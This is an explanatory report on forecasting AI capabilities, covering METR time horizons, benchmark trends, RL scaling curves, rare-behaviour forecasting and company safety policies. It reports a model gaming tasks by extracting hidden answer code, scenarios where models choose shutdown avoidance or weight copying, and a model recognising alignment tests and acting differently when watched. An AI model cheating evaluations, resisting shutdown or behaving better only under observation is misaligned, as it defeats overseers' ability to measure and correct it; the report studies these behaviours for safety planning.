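Benchmarks stop being useful once models approach the maximum score. METR avoids this problem, at least in principle, by measuring difficulty in human time. It records or estimates how long skilled people take on each of its software tasks, then tests models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the model solves half the time. METR assumes that the probability of success falls along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of the human time increases:

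p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time, h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a k of about 0.8. By this formula, GPT-5 would solve about a quarter of the tasks that take a person eight hours.

The horizon of the best models has grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the trend's start date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods. The last column of the table extends each trend for a year from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of about 5.3 hours.

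| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

In November 2026, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This is close to the middle row of the table, but the comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks.

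The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time, but a bias that grows with task length would. Such a bias could arise if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

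Each doubling of the time a task takes people may also not add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, had a horizon of an hour. Part of that growth may have been fast because difficulty barely rises over this range, so a forecaster who extends the trend to longer tasks could overestimate future models.

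Measuring the newest models is harder still:

- Few long tasks have reliable human times. In the January 2026 version, METR had measured people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.
- Models run out of hard tasks. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.
- Some models cheat. In June, METR (2026) found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted such attempts. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

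The trend also applies mainly to work that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new results on tasks relevant to AI research. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

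### How good were the forecasts of 2025 and 2026?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

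Todd's own forecasts, made for a forecasting panel in August 2025, predicted faster AI progress than most. The table compares some of them with other forecasts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems, and *AI 2027* is a scenario of very fast AI progress.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
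| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most of the panel | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | 90% on Cybench in December 2026 | Essentially saturated in April 2026 |
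| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 | About 75% that month |

The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation of the result is still pending and could take several years.

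Todd gives two reasons for the slow forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how fast low scores can grow. If a score doubles every six months from 2%, it reaches 4% after six months and 32% after two years. Someone who expects the first 2-point gain to repeat every six months would forecast only 10% after two years.

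Cotra (2026) describes a similar mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra then raised the forecast to over 100 hours, which may prove too high if the best models' time horizon was about a working week in November.

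Some people expected faster progress than occurred. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but the actual horizon was just over 2 hours. Todd also reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet.

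Forecasters have clearly tended to underestimate benchmark scores, but their past errors are not a reliable guide to how much to adjust new forecasts. The forecasts cover the same 18 months and many of the same models, so one unexpected acceleration could have made most of them wrong at once. Todd also made only five formal forecasts, and three of the results fell within the stated ranges.

New benchmarks can be even harder to forecast than old ones. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every part of it, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. A forecaster in March had no trend on this test to extend and could only have guessed from how quickly models had improved on earlier ones.

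### Was Claude Mythos Preview a break in the trend?

Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measures exploit development. A forecaster who extended the trend since early 2025 would have expected a model with its score in about November 2026, but it arrived in April. If a developer had scheduled a safeguard that takes 12 months to build to be ready in November, it would still have had 7 months of work left when the model arrived.

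Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead of the same trend, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. Some commentators had seen little difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and partly because many of the benchmarks were almost saturated, so a much better model could score only slightly higher. The gap became clear on newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

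Whether a model breaks the trend also depends on which models are used to draw the trend line. *Claude Mythos #3* reports an analysis of general ability by Ramez Naam, who found that Mythos was well above the trend line for Anthropic's models but not above the one for all developers. On this view, Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI and narrowly passed it. Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the analysis was meaningful. Someone planning for the most capable model from any developer needs the trend line for all developers. Anthropic's safety staff also need to know that their company's models are improving faster than before.

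Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a model can be exactly on trend and still bring a huge jump in practical impact. For example, a capability index can rise steadily through the level at which a model's exploits begin to work against real software. A forecaster needs to know where that level is as well as how fast the index is rising.

### Why trends break

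New training methods can change the rate of progress. Reinforcement learning has driven large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and these are also the areas where many forecasts were too low. AI may now be speeding up its own development too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, but warned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the acceleration is real and continues, even an exponential trend fitted to past models will underestimate future progress.

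Saturation has the opposite effect. Scores level off near the maximum, so progress seems to slow even if models are improving as fast as before. Evaluators can add harder tasks, but this can also change the trend. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, though the models had not changed.

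Human time may stop being a good measure of difficulty for very long tasks. Cotra argues that people can usually divide a several-month project into smaller pieces, so a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length. The horizon could then jump from weeks to years. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because splitting up a large project well is itself a long task.

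Effort aimed at a benchmark can raise its scores faster than the underlying ability improves. The best setups for SWE-bench Verified include prompts and steps designed for its kind of problem, which helps to explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost twice as well with them. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, although people disagree about what the gap means. Not every fast rise has this cause. Zhang and colleagues checked whether leading models had scored higher on a 2025 mathematics competition because they had seen its questions in training, and found no clear evidence of this.

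Finally, people choose which trends to report. A writer can describe the time horizon as doubling every 89 days or every 196 days and cite METR either way. Smooth graphs also attract more attention than irregular ones, so the best-known trends have partly been selected for holding so far. A forecaster can guard against this by choosing the benchmark, the starting date and the set of models before looking at the newest results.

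### What a safety planner can learn from each kind of forecast

A trend by calendar date covers every developer, including those that publish nothing about their runs. A government can use it to plan further ahead than any single training run. METR used such trends when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, extrapolating past progress to judge the risks from further development over the next six months, assuming no trend broke.

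Even an uncertain trend can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the best models have a horizon of 40 hours and a developer thinks models will become dangerous at 160 hours, which is two doublings away. Two doublings would take about 7 months at the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, or 13 months at the long-run rate of 196 days. If a safeguard takes 12 months to build, the developer should start almost immediately in either case.

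But a developer cannot use a trend to predict whether its next run will end up above or below the line. Trends based on release dates also lag, because developers have models internally before releasing them. And extrapolating a trend assumes that the industry will carry on as before, so it cannot show what would change if a developer made its next model smaller.

A forecast for one run can help with that choice, because the forecaster can change the planned compute or data and compare the predicted results. A developer can also learn from it that a particular model will be well ahead of the trend. But it doesn't predict when the rest of the industry will reach the same capabilities. A developer might correctly forecast that its own model will be harmless and cancel a safeguard, and then a competitor might release a dangerous model three months later.

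## What do pretraining forecasts leave out?

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 100%, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Both runs used the same model, with the same pretraining loss, so even a perfect forecast of that loss could not have been used to predict the difference in scores.

A pretraining forecast describes the base model. After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes that model and trains it by reinforcement learning, and users give it tools, time to reason, and software that lets it act as an agent. Predicting what the finished system can do requires predicting the effect of all these steps.

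### From base model to coding agent

Base models almost always fail agent tasks, often because they cannot write a valid instruction to a tool. Their scores are therefore poor predictors of how well they will do after post-training. To find a better predictor, *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten public base models' results on various tests with their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

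Ordinary coding tests varied widely in how well they predicted the agents' scores. HumanEval, the test on which OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance, had a rank correlation of −0.39 with those scores (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). With only ten models, a correlation this size can easily arise by chance, so HumanEval was probably of little or no use for predicting the order. The best ordinary test, in which models complete code using other files in the same project, had a correlation of 0.83.

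Yu and colleagues' own method uses a stronger agent to do most of the work:

1. Record a leading agent as it solves a software problem.
2. Replay the recording and run the problem's tests after every change to the code.
3. Find the decisive step, the first one after which the tests pass.
4. Show the base model everything before that step and see how it handles the step itself.

They measured the last part in three ways: how much probability the base model gives to the agent's successful edit, in bits per byte; whether it picks that edit over three that fail the tests; and whether it can write a working edit itself in 32 attempts. On recordings from a separate benchmark, DeepSWE, these measures had rank correlations of 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95 with SWE-bench Verified scores. When the researchers measured bits per byte over every step of the recordings, the first correlation fell to 0.92, which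 fits the evidence that a few relevant tokens predict ability better than an average over all tokens.

These results concern the order of the models, and Yu and colleagues did not forecast any scores. A smaller experiment shows why the difference matters. They gave three base models identical fine-tuning and compared the results with those of the public versions:

| Base model | Bits per byte on the decisive edit | Score after identical fine-tuning | Score of the public version |
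|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.092 | 61.2% | 69.2% |

The order is the same in every column, but the public versions scored 7 to 10 points higher. Their developers had used different post-training, and the test software also differed. A forecaster who knew everything about the base model would still have had to guess what post-training and test software would be used.

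The method also works only after pretraining, and it needs an agent that has already solved the problems. A developer can use it to choose between its own base models, but not to learn about an ability that no agent has yet.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Developers are spending much more on this stage than they used to. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that an S-shaped curve describes the gains:

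R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute.
- R₀ is the share at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which R approaches as compute grows.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose R₀ is 30%, A is 65%, B is 1 and C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour of work by one processor). The model then succeeds 47.5% of the time after 5,000 GPU-hours, 61.8% after 50,000 and 63.3% after 100,000.

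In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the earliest part, and it had a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law fitted to the same data had a ceiling of 100%. When they continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, the success rate levelled off near 65%. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, and the results again stayed close to the curve. They estimated from three repeated runs that the ceiling had an error margin of 2 percentage points.

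The longest of these extrapolations is less than threefold, while Marin extrapolated loss 300-fold. Doubling the compute is also an easy test if the curve has already begun to flatten. In the worked example, a forecast of no improvement between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours would be wrong by only 1.5 points.

The ceiling depends on the recipe too. In one comparison, calculating the model's output with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised it, although the model learned more slowly at first. Some recipes that performed better early in training performed worse later. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

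The main obstacle to forecasting the curve before pretraining is that Khatri and colleagues estimate it from the early part of a reinforcement-learning run, which can't start until the base model exists. They leave laws that connect reinforcement learning to model size and pretraining compute for future work. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 that have begun this work. Tan and colleagues cover mathematics, and Shen and colleagues relate the gains from reinforcement learning to pretraining.

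### Does the curve hold on other tasks?

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to performance on problems from the same collection they trained on. Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts on other subjects as well. They trained one version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 training steps. They then continued training to step 350, which brought the total compute to nearly twice that used by step 200.

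Up to step 200, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable, so a forecaster at that point could not have told from the fit which to trust. Afterwards, the version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other version levelled off and the straight line predicted too much improvement. Both formulas gave reliable forecasts for mathematics tests, but their forecasts for coding and planning were much less stable.

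Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that a commercial model's success on its training tasks grew linearly, and that its performance on tasks not used in training improved smoothly. Meta calls the gains predictable, but the announcement contains no earlier forecast to compare them with.

The same training can also have opposite effects on different models. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems as the Qwen model, it got better at many non-mathematical tasks on which Qwen got worse, and vice versa. A developer who correctly forecasts a gain in mathematics cannot infer from it how the model's abilities in biology or hacking will change.

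Letting the base model try many times can reveal much, but not all, of these abilities in advance. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, the Qwen base model succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts but solved 34% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 9.9% and 51%.

A small sample of a base model's answers can miss strategies that become common after training. Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in 16 answers per question before and after training, and 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a binary search. The base model might have produced a binary search in a larger sample, but a developer who saw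 only 16 answers would not have expected it to become the usual approach.

Rewards can be hard to forecast well. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small agents, not language models, in two game environments (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026). The average reward did not extrapolate well, because the game's designer chooses the size of the rewards and they do not rise steadily as an agent learns. The researchers had more success with Elo ratings, which they calculated by counting the agent with the higher reward on each level as the winner. These ratings followed a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which the team used to forecast runs with up to 100 times more compute.

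An Elo forecast predicts how often a larger agent will beat a smaller one, but not which tasks the larger agent can complete. In one of the games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues therefore doubt that scaling laws exist for every reinforcement-learning environment.

### Gains from outside the model

After training, the weights stay fixed, but the system can still improve. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains". The team, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three kinds:

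- Inference gain comes from using more compute to run the model, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts.
- Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, fine-tuning for a narrow purpose and teams of agents.
- Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a government's expertise.

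They expect three further sources to matter more in future: robot bodies, models that keep learning after release, and the combined effects of many interacting AI systems.

Because of inference gain, a model's ability depends on how much is spent running it. Suppose an agent finds a working attack in 2% of attempts, each attempt costs $50, and the attempts are independent. Then $1,000 buys 20 attempts and a 33% chance of at least one success, while $10,000 buys 200 attempts and a 98% chance. The extra attempts are useful only if the attacker can recognise a success, which is easy for a software exploit but hard for a plan that takes months to carry out.

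Extra compute can also help a weaker model match a stronger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's o3-mini using a technique that combines many of its own answers. A forecaster who judged the small model harmless from its size and pretraining compute could have been wrong even if they were right about its training.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurately extrapolating how the error rate on a mathematics competition changes as models reason for longer. But the relationship between reasoning length and ability can change during training. When Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning, its reasoning on some tests became longer, then much shorter, then longer again as its results improved. Meta also found that several agents working in parallel did better than one agent reasoning for longer, with a similar waiting time.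 A curve for a single agent would not have included this gain.

Systems gains depend on software that may not exist at the time of the forecast. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Big Sleep, an agent that Google DeepMind built by connecting a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown vulnerability. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Such systems cost far less than pretraining, and once somebody publishes a good design, anyone can copy it.

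Gains from assets such as specialised data may be large, but they are the hardest to measure from outside. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. A developer without access to a government's data cannot test how much it would improve a model for the government's own uses.

### How much weight can forecasts of these gains bear?

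Goemans and colleagues write that it is currently difficult to make forecasting reliable enough for frontier safety decisions to depend on it. They consider inference gains the most promising to forecast, because scaling laws for them are starting to appear. Systems gains are harder to extrapolate, although researchers can measure how much typical tools and prompts help. It is difficult to estimate even the present level of asset gains and the effects of wide deployment.

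This is the judgement of specialists in a position paper, who did not test any forecasts. It agrees with published work on inference and reinforcement learning, where the extrapolations are recent and mostly short. Goemans and colleagues still want developers to invest in forecasting, especially of the gap between a model's measured performance and what people could get from it with better methods.

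They also consider the objection that the base model still limits what tools or extra compute can achieve. Many of the best-known systems gains did use leading models, including Big Sleep. The team replies that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level, even if the most capable systems still need the best models. Forecasts could also be far off even if the objection is correct. A better base model may nearly always make a better agent, as in the work by Yu and colleagues, but the same model can still score 70% with one setup and 100% with another.

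### Why dangerous abilities are harder to forecast

Small models mostly fail dangerous tasks completely, which leaves no trend to extend unless someone can supply hints.

Good tests are also scarce. Experts have to write them, and a test of work that takes a person days may well have only 20 tasks. If a model completes half of 20 tasks, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real improvement of 10 points from one model to the next. Developers have reasons to keep the tests secret, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge might help someone build a weapon, and a published test may end up in training data. But outsiders who cannot see the results cannot fit a curve to them or check a developer's forecast against them.

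Every method so far also starts from a named task, so none covers a misuse that nobody has thought of. A forecast of general ability can indicate that surprises are becoming more likely, but not what they will be.

The last step is to get from a test score to what a person could do with the model. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers increasingly ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" This is more useful than asking what the model can do in principle, but the forecast then depends on the person as well as the model.

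Suppose a harmful laboratory project involves ten decisions, and a model gives the right advice on each with 80% probability. A novice who follows all the advice without noticing any mistakes would get all ten right about 11% of the time. A trained biologist would notice many of the mistakes and do better, but might have succeeded without the model. The added danger is the difference between what each person achieves with the model and without it, which the 80% score does not measure. To measure it, researchers need trials like RAND's on planning biological attacks, in which only some people have the model. To forecast it before training, they would need such trials for several smaller models.

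### Forecasting rare behaviour

Small tests can miss rare failures. If a model gives out dangerous instructions once in 100,000 requests, a test with 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing it. With a million such requests a day, the model would give out dangerous instructions about ten times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast these failures before release.

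Their method starts from the fact that a model's answers vary. A request that the model refuses nearly every time may still succeed once in a thousand tries. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every request in a test set, either from the probabilities the model gives to a particular harmful answer or by collecting many answers. Then they take the ten highest values and fit this formula:

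−ln Q(n) = k × n^(−c)

One request in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n), and k and c are constants. The formula has the same form as the one OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's coding results, with the number of requests in place of compute.

For example, suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Each tenfold increase in requests then multiplies −ln Q by two-thirds:

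| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous request |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% |

The researchers tried this on several Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones. Forecasts that are too low are more harmful than those that are too high, because they make a model seem safer than it is.

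Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead collected full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and they share the ones that work. The researchers also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular model receives billions of requests.

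### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Jones and colleagues used the same method to forecast a model's bad choices. They wrote scenarios with two possible actions, where the bad one gave the model more power, kept it from being switched off or let it copy its weights elsewhere. They then varied the instructions a business might give the model, using 100,000 versions, and forecast the highest probability of the bad action. The average error was 5 percentage points. It was 14 points in the cases where no tested instruction had made the bad action the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

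A model that chooses to copy its weights in a multiple-choice question shows a tendency. It may have no idea how to get past a company's security. Another model may be able to do so and never try. One success under favourable conditions is enough to demonstrate a capability, but to measure a tendency, researchers need to know how often the model does something in the situations it will actually meet. The forecasting methods differ in the same way:

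| Method | What it forecasts | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|
| Loss scaling laws | Text prediction, which is neither a capability at a particular task nor a tendency | Before pretraining |
| Model ladders and hints | Capability | Before pretraining |
| Trends in past models' results | Capability | Before pretraining |
| Yu and colleagues' decisive steps | Capability after post-training, as a ranking | After pretraining |
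| Khatri and colleagues' curve | Capability on tasks like those in training | Early in reinforcement learning |
| Jones and colleagues' rare behaviours | Tendency, including how often safeguards fail | After training |
| OpenAI's simulated deployment | Tendency | After training |

None of these methods forecasts a tendency before pretraining. Tendencies depend heavily on post-training, which a developer may still be changing shortly before release. Small models are also an uncertain guide, because a model too weak to deceive anyone gives little evidence of whether a stronger one would.

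Even after training, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research found that a near-final version of Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. The model often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated. Meta's follow-up found early evidence that this affected the model's behaviour in a small subset of alignment tests, none about dangerous abilities, and Meta released the model. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, a forecast of misbehaviour over a million requests that is extrapolated from those tests will be too low, even if the curve fits the test results well.

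Before training, a developer can therefore forecast some of what a model will be able to do, but has little basis for forecasting whether it will misuse those abilities. A developer who expects a highly capable model has to prepare safeguards before knowing how it will tend to behave.

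## How do company policies and laws use capability forecasts?

Some developers deal with this uncertainty by deciding in advance which abilities would require which safeguards. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised stricter protections if a model exceeded certain capability levels. Anthropic (2026), announcing the policy's latest rewrite, calls these promises "if-then" commitments and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

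An if-then commitment consists of a capability threshold, a test and a set of safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), one threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker try to get useful results from a version of the model without safety training. If they cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, Anthropic must protect it against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state groups. Anthropic introduced these safeguards for some of its models in May 2025.

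Developers need capability forecasts because they test their models only at intervals and take time to add safeguards. Anthropic allowed about a month for a full round of tests, and models keep improving between rounds. Testing at intervals is safe only if a model cannot cross a threshold before the next test, and a developer needs a forecast to know that.

### Safety margins

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning evaluations. In the first version (May 2024), the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that also counts better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version gives each evaluation an alert threshold, a score below the dangerous level. A model that reaches this score might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests.

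The alert also has to leave enough time to prepare the safeguards. If the score rises at a steady rate,

alert score = dangerous score − monthly improvement × (months between tests + months to prepare) − measurement error

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it solves 60% of a set of tasks. The developer tests every 6 months, needs 9 months to prepare, expects the score to rise by 2 percentage points a month, and allows 5 points for measurement error. The alert score is then 60 − 2 × (6 + 9) − 5 = 25%.

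The worst case is a model that scores just below the alert, because the developer does nothing until the next test. The table shows what happens to a model that scores 24% in month 0, if the measurement is exact:

| Actual improvement per month | Score at the next test (month 6) | Dangerous level reached | Safeguards ready | Time without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 36% | Month 18 | Month 15 | None |
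| 3 points | 42% | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| 4 points | 48% | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months |

The margin is only as reliable as the forecast of monthly improvement used to set it. A developer can lower the alert score to be safer, but will then get more false alarms.

An alert score on a test can't give early warning if the ability appears abruptly, for example if models stay at 1% until shortly before they reach 60%. The developer then needs an easier test on which models improve earlier. Anthropic used one in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy for the threat of automated AI research. It considered the more dangerous abilities ruled out as long as a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

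### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic has rewritten its policy several times. The table compares three versions. The entries for versions 2.2 and 3.4 are based on the policy texts, while those for version 1.0 are based on the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and a summary in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| Version | When Anthropic tests or reports | Role of forecasts | If safeguards are not ready |
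|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Tests at 4 times the effective compute or after 3 months | A fixed buffer of 6 times the effective compute | Pause development and deployment |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Full tests at 4 times the effective compute or after 6 months | "Informal forecasts" of results at the next test | Use interim measures, or stop training models at least as capable |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk reports every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | Expected progress can be enough to meet a threshold | Delay only in certain situations involving competitors |

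The buffer in version 1.0 worked like an alert threshold. A model that passed its tests was supposed to stay below the dangerous level until it had six times as much effective compute. The next test came at four times as much, which left some room for error and for the time testing took. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough "to make confident predictions about the precise buffer".

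Effective compute is a kind of forecast. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a fourfold increase in effective compute means that a pretrained model has improved on relevant tasks as much as it would have with four times the training compute. Measuring this requires a scaling trend for those tasks, and Anthropic called the method an open research question. Anthropic had no comparable measure for improvements from fine-tuning, better prompts and tools, so it measured those improvements by elapsed time, using a period of six months.

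Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to "make informal forecasts" of how much further training and elicitation would improve test results before the next full round of testing. The policy set no standard of accuracy for these forecasts. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it aimed to improve them until people could rely on them "for risk judgments", which implies that people could not yet do so. In another footnote, it wrote that estimating the effects of future improvements made after training was very difficult.

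To compensate for weak forecasts, the policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. This limit was optional, but it is one of the few provisions under which an expected result could directly restrict a training run.

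### When nobody can tell whether a model crossed the threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic explained why it was replacing this system. It had found capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

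Inconclusive tests also make a forecast hard to check. If a developer predicts that a model will cross a threshold in March, and the tests that month do not show whether it did, nobody can say whether the forecast was right.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations. The goals in its published safety roadmap are not firm commitments either, although Anthropic promises to grade its progress. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

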